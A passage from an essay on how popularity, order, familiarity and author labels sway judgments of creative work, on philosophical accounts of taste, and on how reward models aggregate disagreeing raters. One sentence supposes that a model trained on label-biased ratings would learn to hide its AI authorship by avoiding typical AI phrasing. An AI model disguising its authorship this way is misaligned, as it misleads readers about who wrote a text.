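Suppose three newcomers arrive. The probability that they choose A, A and B, in that order, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, so A gains exactly two downloads with probability 3/12, or 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/4 for gaining none, one or all three.

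This holds for any number of newcomers. If n people arrive and k of them choose A, each particular order of their choices has probability

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After a thousand newcomers, A is as likely to have gained 3 downloads as 500, and its final share can fall anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. One of the two songs ends up with more than 90% of the downloads in about a fifth of all runs. If the newcomers had tossed coins instead, A's share would almost always be between 45% and 55%.

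Early choices have by far the most influence. The first newcomer moves A's share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The share soon stabilizes, so in any single run it looks like a firm judgment of the two songs.

Real listeners have tastes, and adding even a little taste to the model changes the long-run result. Suppose each newcomer copies with probability c and otherwise follows their own taste, which favours A with probability q. Then

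chance that A gets the next download = c × (A's current share) + (1 − c) × q

Whenever A's share is above q, this chance is lower than the share, so the share tends to fall, and it tends to rise when it is below q. As long as some people choose for themselves, A's share eventually approaches q regardless of the lucky start.

But that can take a very long time. On average the gap between A's share and q shrinks in proportion to N^(−(1 − c)), where N is the total number of downloads. If half the newcomers copy, the gap halves every time the total quadruples. If nine in ten copy, the total has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap, and few songs or stories have an audience that large.

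### Giving unpopular work a false start

Experimenters can test this by giving a work popularity it hasn't earned. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) let real download counts build up and then inverted them. The most popular song got the count and position of the least popular, the second most popular got those of the 47th, and so on through the list. Later visitors saw the false counts, and the website added their real downloads to them.

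For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inversion didn't last for the market as a whole. The inversion also reduced total downloads, probably because visitors tried the songs at the top of the list and liked them less.

A single vote can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An added up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An added down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

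These results differ from Music Lab's because people had the comment in front of them and still judged it differently. An early vote could also change a comment's score by attracting more voters, or voters who were easier to please. Sean Taylor, one of the three researchers, explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that they could follow the same users over time and found little sign that false votes drew in a different kind of person. The share of up-votes changed within groups of users, so Taylor and his co-authors concluded that a change of opinion was at least part of the effect.

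It isn't clear how general this pattern is. On the same site, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed the effect, but comments on economics, IT, "fun" and general news did not. Duncan Watts, of the Music Lab team, suggested to MIT News that the site's users might simply have been inclined to vote positively. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) tested random votes on Reddit. Some developers have used Reddit votes as training labels. A random up-vote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a random down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a random down-vote lowered the final score by 37%, and the evidence that an up-vote raised it was mixed.

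Down-votes may have done more damage on Reddit because it sorts comments by score. A comment that loses a point can drop down the page, where fewer people will see it and correct the mistake. The 37% figure also warrants caution because a few comments with very high scores strongly affect the averages.

### Why many false starts fade

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that popularity sways people's choices, but that a less appealing option that gets ahead early will usually lose its lead. Van de Rijt split the original Music Lab downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the ranking moved closer to the independent listeners' ranking between the two halves, whereas it should have moved further away if early luck had compounded.

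The table gives the average correlation between a world's ranking and the independent ranking. The benchmark is the correlation for a same-sized sample of independent downloads, which shows how closely a world would be expected to match the independent ranking if the counts had no influence.

| Experiment | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark for the later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
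| List ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

By the later half, the worlds had almost caught up with the benchmark when songs were shown in a grid, but they were still some way behind when songs were shown in a ranked list. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors to each world had no guidance among 48 unknown songs, so many missed the best ones and downloaded mediocre ones. Once the download counts contained some information, later visitors could use them to find better songs, which helped correct the errors caused by too little listening.

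The data from the inversion experiment look less alarming when followed over time. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the false counts favoured the less appealing song, and in all 20 its advantage shrank. The original top song had to recover from last place, but in the later half of the experiment it had drawn level with its rival in one world (75 downloads to 74) and was well ahead in the other (99 to 58). This is compatible with the finding that false popularity became real for most songs, because a weak song could gain many extra downloads and still be losing ground when the experiment ended.

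Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between two options on seven questions, mostly about matters of taste such as wallpaper, modern art and music. When people couldn't see what others had chosen, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option. Van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of more than 100 votes to fewer than 10. The first hundred people to see the counts split about evenly, and later ones increasingly chose the other option. By the end, the option that most people chose without seeing any votes had won a majority on all seven questions.

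The result changed when people could no longer see every option. In this version, each participant could choose only from the options that two earlier participants had chosen, and if those two had made the same choice, the computer repeated it. The less popular option now kept its lead on two of the seven questions, one about an election and one about environmental ideas. Van de Rijt concludes that when an inferior option stays on top, it is usually because people had little chance to try anything else. That fits Music Lab, where the ranked list hid songs at the bottom and the worlds recovered more slowly.

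### When the options are close

If the less appealing of two options takes an early lead, that lead is much more likely to last when the two are almost equally appealing. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) start from the condition that the less appealing option can keep a majority only if, at some share above one half, the next person's chance of choosing it is greater than that share. For example, if 60% of people have chosen it so far, more than 60% of the next ones must choose it too, or its lead shrinks.

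Influence that grows gradually with popularity often fails to meet this condition. But many people seem to care much more about which option is ahead than about how far ahead it is, so their choices jump when one option overtakes the other. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less appealing option can stay in the lead if this jump is larger than the gap in appeal, which is the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when they are equally popular.

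Suppose readers choose story B over story A by 52% to 48% when the two are equally popular, and a story's chance of being chosen jumps by 15 points when it moves from just behind to just ahead. Once A is just ahead, its chance of being the next choice is 48% plus half the jump, or 55.5%, so it can keep a narrow lead indefinitely. If readers prefer B by 60% to 40%, the same jump raises A's chance to only 47.5%, and B catches up.

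Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three earlier experiments. For 28 questions, the jump was larger than the gap in appeal, and the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of them. This happened for only 5 of the other 29. However, the less appealing option gained a lasting lead only on political statements and trivia questions, and participants in the political experiment learned only which party's supporters agreed more. The seven questions about taste, all from van de Rijt's experiment, had gaps in appeal too large for the less appealing option to gain a lasting lead.

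There is little direct evidence for the prediction that early popularity locks in the winners among nearly equal works of creative writing. The prediction is still worrying, because developers increasingly ask people to choose between two competent texts during post-training. Crowds will probably reject a bad story even after a lucky start, but they are much less reliable at deciding which of two good stories is better. Two committees of NeurIPS reviewers were similarly unreliable at choosing between good papers, even without download counts to influence them.

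### Playing order

Some influences can affect a judge who doesn't know what others think. At the Queen Elisabeth piano competition, the organisers draw lots to decide the order in which finalists perform. *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) examines eleven of these competitions, each with twelve finalists, and finds that pianists who played early tended to rank lower. Because the order was random, a pianist's ranking depended partly on luck, even with a jury of experts.

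Pianists who ranked higher because of a favourable draw also had more success later with recordings and critics. The draw let Ginsburgh and van Ours separate the effect of ranking well from the effect of playing well. A prize can establish a pianist's reputation, and people who hear of that reputation years later can't tell how much of it came from the draw.

One possible explanation is that the finalists all play a concerto written for the competition, so the jury knows it better each evening. Judges may also save their top marks in case someone better comes along. Either way, giving each judge a different order, as the consensual assessment technique does, would spread the advantage among the performers, but judges at a live concert must all hear them in the same order.

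### Repeated exposure

People often come to like things simply because they have seen them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, James Cutting (2003) asked whether this helps to keep famous paintings famous. Cutting counted how often each of 132 Impressionist images appeared in books in the Cornell University library. Adults choosing between two matched paintings tended to prefer the one reproduced more often, whether or not they recognised it. Children's preferences showed no such pattern.

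Frequently printed paintings might also be better, and adults might notice this more than children do. To test this, Cutting briefly showed students the less familiar images a few times during a lecture course. Afterwards, the students no longer preferred the more famous ones, so some of the advantage of being in the canon probably came from familiarity.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) pointed out that all the paintings in Cutting's study were respectable works by serious artists, so it couldn't show what exposure does to bad ones. They repeated the classroom experiment with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom many critics despise, and used the Victorian painter John Everett Millais for comparison. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not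 decline in the same way.

This is good evidence against the view that familiarity alone determines taste. Repeated viewing may give people time to notice how good or bad a painting is. But the study compared only two artists, and Kinkade's sweetness might tire people for reasons that don't apply to other bad art. The result is also compatible with Cutting's, because exposure could make people prefer the famous paintings among good ones and still make them like bad ones less. Familiarity would then again matter most where differences in quality are small.

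### Who people think wrote it

Readers also judge the same text differently when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, with versions by the language model GPT-4. Some people saw no labels, others saw correct ones, and others saw labels that swapped the authors. The labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points toward whichever text people believed a human had written. Among 13 AI models that judged the same passages, the shift was 34.3 points.

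*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing that found a bias in the same direction. People rated work lower when they learned that AI had produced it, and changing the kind of writing or the way it was presented did little to reduce the bias.

Readers can reasonably value a poem less when they learn that an AI wrote it. A poem about losing a child means something different if nobody lost a child, and a reader who values it less for that reason hasn't misread the words. But a reward model usually receives only the text. If authorship labels affected the ratings, the reward model can fit the difference only through features of the text, and the closest match may be the phrases and rhythms typical of AI. A model trained with that reward would then learn to hide its authorship by avoiding them, which could improve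 its prose or merely replace one set of habits with another.

### Which influences reach the training data

A blind comparison, in which a rater reads two unlabelled texts without seeing anyone else's opinion, removes several but not all of these influences.

| Influence | How it can enter training data | Effect of a blind comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | Scores from websites serve as labels | Removes it |
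| Ranked lists and prizes | Some works get more readers, reviews and reprints | Gives both texts a reader, but doesn't undo past advantages |
| Order | A rater favours the first or second text | Remains, but random order balances it across raters |
| Repeated exposure | Raters prefer styles they know from the canon or from daily reading | Leaves it in place |
| Author labels | Ratings reflect the author's name or the word "AI" | Removes the label, but raters may still guess |

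Votes from websites are the most exposed to social influence, though not all of the resulting error ends up in a reward model. When comments get early up-votes or down-votes by luck, their wording doesn't predict which they got. Over many comments this error behaves like noise, and the main remedy is more data. Herding that depends on the subject is harder to remove. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, early up-votes inflated scores in politics but not in "fun", so a model trained on those scores could come to treat political content as a sign of quality.

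Popularity also exaggerates differences. Van de Rijt accepts that showing download counts to listeners in the Music Lab experiment widened the gaps between songs, even where it didn't change their order. A model trained to predict the number of votes would learn those inflated gaps. Training it only on which of two texts received more votes avoids part of this problem, but keeps any mistakes in the order, which are most likely when the texts are close in appeal.

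Reputations and canons cause a different problem because we can observe only one history. Suppose a style of short story became fashionable partly by luck, and thousands of writers then imitated it. The effects of that luck are no longer random across texts, because the style's features now occur together with publication, prizes and praise. A model can learn those features from pretraining data, where much-reprinted works may appear many times, and again from raters who grew up reading such stories.

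Neither blind comparison nor adding raters with the same reading habits can remove that shared history. Developers can check for part of it by asking raters whether they recognise a text or its style, and by comparing readers with different amounts of exposure, as Cutting did with adults and children. They will need to repeat these checks because people now read a great deal of AI-written text, which may change what sounds familiar to them.

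## Is there a stable quality beneath the disagreement?

Readers may disagree about which of two stories is better because they are judging the same quality and some of them get it wrong, because they have different tastes, or because they had no preference until someone made them choose. A dataset of split votes can look the same in all three cases, but only in the first is there a single correct ranking for a model to learn.

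### Hume's true judges

The classic case for a common quality is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume first concedes that beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the text, and that people agree less than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but when critics discuss particular works, they turn out to mean different things by those words, as raters may with "helpful" or "creative".

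Nobody believes that all tastes are equal when two works differ greatly in quality. Hume compares ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton to calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He thinks human nature makes certain qualities pleasing, but many readers fail to feel the pleasure because they are hurried, know little of that kind of writing, or are a friend or rival of the author. On this view, most disagreement is error, so it makes sense to ask the people who make the fewest errors. Hume's "true judge" has good sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, experience comparing many works, and no prejudice. For him, the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

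Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Each had noticed something real that everyone else missed, and a majority vote would have overruled them both.

Hume's rules of good writing are generalisations about what has pleased people, so experience can overturn them. The Renaissance poet Ariosto tells incoherent stories, mixes the comic with the serious and keeps interrupting himself. Hume believes readers enjoy Ariosto's clarity and invention despite these faults. But if the supposed faults were what pleased readers, Hume says, they couldn't be faults, and critics would have to change the rule. Developers could treat a rubric the same way and drop a criterion that penalises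 what good readers enjoy.

Some differences in taste remain, and Hume considers them blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. Scholars disagree about how much variety this allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some take the true judges to be ideal critics who never disagree, while others take them to be real people with different leanings. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes their blameless differences. On that reading, even a panel of perfect raters wouldn't produce a single ranking of everything.

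### Finding the judges

The best-known objection is that Hume's standard is circular. If good works are the ones that true judges approve of, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good works, we can't identify either without first identifying the other.

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has an independent starting point in the test of time. Some works, such as Homer's, have pleased readers across many centuries and countries. Critics can study these works to learn what tends to please, and use the resulting rules to find out who notices small beauties and flaws. Those people can then judge new works. Praising a masterpiece is little evidence of taste, since everyone does it. Windsor's example is a viewer who shows a more delicate taste by noticing that one hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large. Developers could test raters similarly, by slightly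 damaging a good story and seeing who notices.

This reply avoids the circle, but it depends entirely on the test of time, whose results have sometimes depended on accident. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and didn't recover until the early twentieth. Hume's own examples haven't all lasted either. He thought ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was as absurd as ranking Ogilby with Milton, but most modern critics prefer Bunyan, as Jon Robson points out in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*.

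Robson nonetheless argues that passing the test is evidence that a work is excellent. He doesn't count failure as evidence against a work, because works get lost and critics have dismissed others over the author's sex, race or class. Critics in different centuries don't share fashions, friendships or viewing conditions, so these don't easily explain a very long consensus. The argument requires critics to be fairly independent. Robson accepts that they influence each other but notes that later critics often reject what earlier ones praised. Against the worry that familiarity keeps the canon in place, he cites the experiment in which students liked Kinkade's paintings less the more they saw them.

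Robson gives good reasons to believe that Homer is worth reading, but a reward model has to rank one work above another. His test treats a lasting reputation as evidence of quality but doesn't treat neglect as evidence against it, so it can't rank a famous poem above a neglected one. Robson also restricts his examples to reputations that have lasted well over a century. No AI-written story has existed that long, so for new writing Hume's standard is only as reliable as the judges.

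*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that large language models may come closest to Hume's true critics. They have had more practice and made more comparisons than any person could. But Hume's critics must also be free from prejudice, and author labels swayed Haverals and Martin's AI judges even more than they swayed people. A model trained on centuries of praise also learns from whatever accidents helped produce that praise.

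### A taste for each group

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argues that people acquire taste through upbringing and education, which raises the question of how the true judges were educated. He also argues that a work of art has meaning only for someone who has learned its code. People who learned the code at home as children tend to forget that they learned it and experience their taste as natural. Bourdieu writes that "taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," because people also use their taste to mark their place in society.

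The book draws on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. As part of the survey, respondents chose three favourites from a list of 16 musical works. Among working-class respondents with few or no qualifications, 65% chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* and 1% chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Among upper-class respondents with the most selective qualifications, 11.5% chose the Strauss and 29.5% the Bach. Random noise couldn't produce a difference that large. Still, about 70% of the highly educated group didn't choose the Bach, so a person's group doesn't reliably predict their taste.

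Bourdieu also reports that working-class audiences expected to get involved in a story and disliked formal experiments that kept them at a distance, while educated audiences often valued the form itself. Fifteenth-century Italian patrons admired paintings partly for the cost of the gold and ultramarine. A modern critic who ignores the price of the paint is using a different standard, not measuring the patrons' standard more accurately.

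Researchers who label data for machine learning have developed a related approach called perspectivism. They keep each rater's answer instead of taking a majority vote, which would erase the differences of belief and experience that Kraus and Kroll want to preserve. Perspectivists don't have to accept Bourdieu's account of class. For stories, the groups that matter may be horror fans and poetry readers.

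An obvious objection is that showing how people acquired a taste doesn't show that it is arbitrary. People learn mathematics at school, and that doesn't make mathematics arbitrary. People who come to enjoy difficult poetry usually feel that they now notice more, not that they have just joined another group. If every group is right by its own standards, it is hard to explain how anyone's taste could improve.

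Windsor revises Hume by suggesting that there are several "worlds" of taste, each with its own good works and good judges, so a reader can become a better judge of horror without becoming a better judge of sonnets. This keeps the idea that judges can improve, but it doesn't settle whether one world is better than another. It could also lead researchers to explain every disagreement by inventing smaller groups, and so to mistake a rater's carelessness for a separate taste. They should therefore accept a proposed group only if they can use it to predict the choices of new members, or the same members' choices between new works.

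### Mozart or Michelangelo?

Sometimes neither more skilled judges nor a narrower group of judges seems likely to settle a disagreement about quality. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems better overall. Chang uses the small-improvement argument to show that they are not equal either.

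Wlodek Rabinowicz (2010) explains the argument by imagining Mozart+, a Mozart who lived slightly longer and composed a little more. Mozart+ is slightly better than Mozart, so if Mozart and Michelangelo were exactly equal, Mozart+ would also be better than Michelangelo. But a few more compositions don't seem enough to settle that comparison. Mozart and Michelangelo therefore can't be equal, even though neither is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a similar example from Joseph Raz, about choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

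If two stories are related like this, a rater has no fact to report about which is better. A rater who must choose anyway may construct a preference. But whether one story is better is a separate question from whether the rater has a settled preference. A reader can prefer Ovid to Horace for life even if neither poet is better, or have no opinion about two stories when one is plainly worse.

Perhaps one artist is more creative and we just can't tell which. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is unlikely, such as whether a cup of coffee or a cup of tea tastes better to you. After drinking both, you may find that neither tastes better, and that making the tea slightly more fragrant wouldn't make it taste better than the coffee. The example is convincing about enjoyment but less so about the quality of a novel, where a reader may well have missed something.

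Philosophers also disagree about what to call the relation. Chang holds that such items are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her chaining argument starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, then improves the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one could "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time. The small-improvement argument matters more for training, because it casts doubt on giving both works a score whether or not Elson is right.

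### Telling the explanations apart

Adding raters can't show whether a majority preference reflects a common quality or a mix of tastes. If each reader has a 60% chance of seeing that story A is better than story B, a majority of 101 randomly chosen readers will choose A about 98% of the time. The same is true if 60% of the population always prefers A and the rest always prefer B.

Asking the same readers again helps distinguish fixed tastes from chance. If each choice is independent and has a 60% chance of favouring A, a reader will repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas a reader with fixed tastes will repeat it every time. Suppose instead that readers have no prior preference, and that A's jokes win it 60% of the votes after a sad story but only 40% after a funny one. Two large panels, one given the sad story first and the other the funny one, would then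 reach opposite verdicts, each with high statistical confidence. Hume would say that readers should judge in a calm and attentive mood. That helps if one mood makes the better story easier to recognise, but if neither story is better, the choice of mood only determines which one wins.

| Explanation | Add raters | Group raters | Ask the same rater again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common quality, judged with error | The majority finds the better work, unless most raters share a bias | Skilled readers from different backgrounds converge | Random errors change, but lasting prejudices repeat |
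| Several tastes | The majority reflects the mix of tastes in the pool | Agreement rises within groups but not between them | Choices mostly repeat |
| No fact beforehand | The majority follows the wording or setting | Grouping helps little, unless groups react differently to the setting | Choices change with wording, order or mood |

A small improvement can also test whether a single quality scale explains readers' choices. Suppose readers split evenly between stories A and B, and a polished version of A, called A+, beats A 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A+ should also beat B 73% of the time. If readers still split nearly evenly between A+ and B, a single scale with the usual noise doesn't fit. A and B could be on a par, or half the readers could strongly prefer B. Small differences could also be easier to see between two versions of the same story, so developers would still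 need to ask the same readers again.

Existing studies don't settle whether there is a stable quality beneath the disagreement. Professional writers agreed with each other about short stories far more than students did, as Hume would expect of practised judges. But Bourdieu would point out that writers also share an education, which could explain their agreement. Comparing skilled readers from different literary traditions would be a better test.

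### What a model should aim at

Each explanation can be right about different pairs of stories. Comparing an incoherent story with a competent one is like Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton, and Hume accepted the equality of tastes only for works that seem nearly equal. When two stories are both accomplished but one is spare and the other ornate, some readers may have lasting preferences that depend on what they have read. Other readers may have no preference until they have to give one on a rating form.

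If a common quality exists, developers can aim for the verdict of good judges, and a single score makes sense. They should then look for more skilled raters, not only a larger number of them. If there are several tastes, the target has to specify a reader. Either the model should write well for a particular person or group, or its developers should say openly whose taste they chose. That target may also change over time. Bourdieu describes how works lose prestige when they become popular, and a model that produces millions of stories in an admired style could make readers tire of that style.

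If neither story is better, the model should remain free to write either. Leaving such pairs out of the ranking would be safer than letting raters declare a tie, because equal scores imply that the slightest improvement to one story makes it better than the other. Training would still use comparisons between these stories and clearly worse ones.

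## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

A reader's choice between two stories may depend on their taste, their mood, how carefully they read and how they interpret the question. The reward model receives only the request, the stories and the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. It lists four sources: facts the rater can see but the data omit, differences in instructions, differences between people, and plain inconsistency.

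One of their experiments tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset of chatbot answers in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They relabelled half of it with GPT-3.5, so that the prompt no longer revealed which instruction applied. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness choices. The model trained on the mixture did so 25% of the time, a compromise that neither instruction called for. Story raters could produce such a mixture by accident if they interpreted "better" in different ways.

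### A vote inside the formula

A reward model that gives each story one score has to combine all these contexts. Developers rarely choose how, because the Bradley-Terry formula already contains a rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank stories by Borda count, which is a story's average chance of beating the others.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of stories, and a fitting procedure that can give each story whatever score minimizes the total penalty. It doesn't assume that raters agree or that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

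The proof is short. When the penalty is at its minimum, a small change to one story's score no longer reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every story A,

sum over rivals X of the predicted P(A beats X) = sum over rivals X of the actual P(A beats X)

So the fitted formula gets every story's total wins right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Suppose A has a higher score than B. If we count each story as winning half the time against itself, A and B face the same opponents. The formula gives A a better chance than B against every one of them, so A's predicted total is higher. Since the predicted totals are correct, A's actual total and Borda count are higher too.

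*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this link back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that the choices followed the formula. The newer theorem also covers people who want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to DPO and to pairs sampled unevenly. When sampling is uneven, the average gives more weight to competing responses that appear more often.

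A neural network can't set each story's score independently, so in practice the theorem describes a tendency. But in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda counts, including where those counts differed from the mean values.

### The story that nobody loves

Suppose three equally large groups of readers compare four stories, two at a time. Each group loves a different story among A, B and C, dislikes the other two, and finds D acceptable. Readers always choose the story they value more, and toss a coin if they value both equally.

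| Story | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Value to group 3 | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.44 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |

When raters compare D with A, group 1 chooses A, but groups 2 and 3 choose D because they find it acceptable and dislike A. D therefore wins two-thirds of these comparisons, and it does equally well against B and C. A and B tie because group 1 chooses A, group 2 chooses B, and group 3 chooses at random.

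The Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce all these results exactly. A, B and C get the same score, and D's score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives D a 1/(1 + e^(−ln 2)) = 2/3 probability of beating each of them. D ranks first although it is nobody's favourite and has the lowest mean value.

The choices don't record how strongly readers prefer one story to another, so group 1's love of A counts for no more than group 2's mild preference for D. If group 1 valued A at 1,000, A's mean value would rise to 334, but the choices and scores would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the general point that the Borda count averages a story's position in each reader's own ranking, while the mean averages the values themselves.

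A developer could not tell from these comparisons that readers differ in their preferences. If all readers were alike and each chose D over any rival two times in three, the data would look the same and the reward model would fit it just as well.

Noisier raters can make the ranking better. Suppose each reader now chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own values as the scores. D still beats A, by 59% to 41%. But if we divide all the values by ten, which makes everyone's choices much noisier, A beats D by 52% to 48%. Readers with a mild preference now choose almost at random, while those who love A still clearly favor it, so the totals start to reflect how strongly readers feel. Shirali and colleagues also construct a case in which noisier choices reverse the learned ranking.

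An editor who had to print one story for everybody could defend putting D first, because any other choice would give two thirds of the readers something they dislike. Ranking by the mean score makes sense only if one reader's 10 is comparable to another's. It also lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Shirali and colleagues defend the mean partly on technical grounds. Comparisons determine each person's values only up to an added constant. A mean ranks the stories the same way whatever those constants are, whereas a rule such as "help the least satisfied reader" can give a different ranking for each set of constants. They accept that the choice is ultimately social. For fiction, I think the choice between averages matters less than the fact that a language model can write a different story for each reader,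 so it rarely has to find one story for everybody.

### When the compromise doesn't win

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring the response that no group strongly objects to. It tends to do so, but not always. If we remove group 3 and story C, we are left with two equal groups and stories A, B and D. The two groups rank every pair of stories in opposite order, so all three stories get the same score, although the mean value is 5.5 for A and B and only 3 for D. D won earlier because two thirds of the readers disliked each of its rivals, and now only half do.

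If group 1 grows to 60% of the readers, A beats both B and D 60% of the time and comes first. If we then add a weak story, E, that everyone values at 2, D's Borda count rises to (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or 0.67, because everyone prefers D to E. A's count stays at 0.6, so D moves into first place, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or D and A still beats every rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests borrowing other rules from voting theory, including ones based on head-to-head winners.

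Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting also gives raters a reason to lie. In this example, the readers who love A could return it to first place by claiming to prefer E to D.

The score therefore depends partly on which rivals the developers included. Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group valued each answer and then worked out the Borda ranking. For 306 questions, or 20%, they could change the ranking just by changing how often each answer appeared as a rival, and for 136 of these they could also change the top answer. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle, the answer that came first was only the second or third preference of each group. However, the respondents had picked one answer from a list, so the researchers had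 to reconstruct the comparisons with a formula.

In post-training, a story is often compared with other outputs of the same model. Its score then reflects how often raters prefer it to that model's typical output, and adding a batch of bad stories could change how the good ones rank against each other.

The damage from disagreement may be modest. Shirali and colleagues also trained a reward model on choices by three simulated groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The model had no information about the groups, but it still ordered 89.6% of the test pairs as the average value did. Real readers differ about more than length, so this figure may not hold for stories.

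### Close, or hard to see?

Raters who want exactly the same thing can still mislead a reward model if they overlook some of what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with the log-odds of a choice, ln(P/(1 − P)), which the Bradley-Terry formula equates with the gap in score:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

A story's value is the judgment the rater would reach after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or greater and varies from pair to pair. The default covers habits such as choosing the text on the left or the longer one. Xing motivates the model with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort, but doesn't derive the whole formula from it.

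When raters split evenly between two stories, the stories may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters who skim miss. For example, a detail in its first paragraph might change the meaning of the last. Bradley-Terry fitting gives both kinds of pair a small gap in score. Applying Bradley-Terry to stories also assumes that careful reading would settle which one is better. That assumption fits Hume's view of taste better than Chang's, on which some works can't be ranked as better, worse or equal.

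Xing gives a simple test of whether any set of scores can reproduce the choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, log-odds are differences between scores, so they must cancel around any loop of comparisons:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the loop cancels and the data pass. The scores are then the true values multiplied by the level of attention, so their order doesn't change. If attention varies between pairs, the loop usually doesn't cancel.

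Suppose story A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A is a quiet story whose strengths take a slow reading, while B and C are adventure stories of plainly different quality. Raters' attention is 0.4 when they compare A with B, 0.2 for A with C, and 2 for B with C. Multiplying each difference in worth by attention gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Raters therefore choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, so the majority picks the better story in every pair. But no set of scores can match all three log-odds, because score differences add up. The first and third would require log-odds of 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 for A over C, and the actual value is 0.4.

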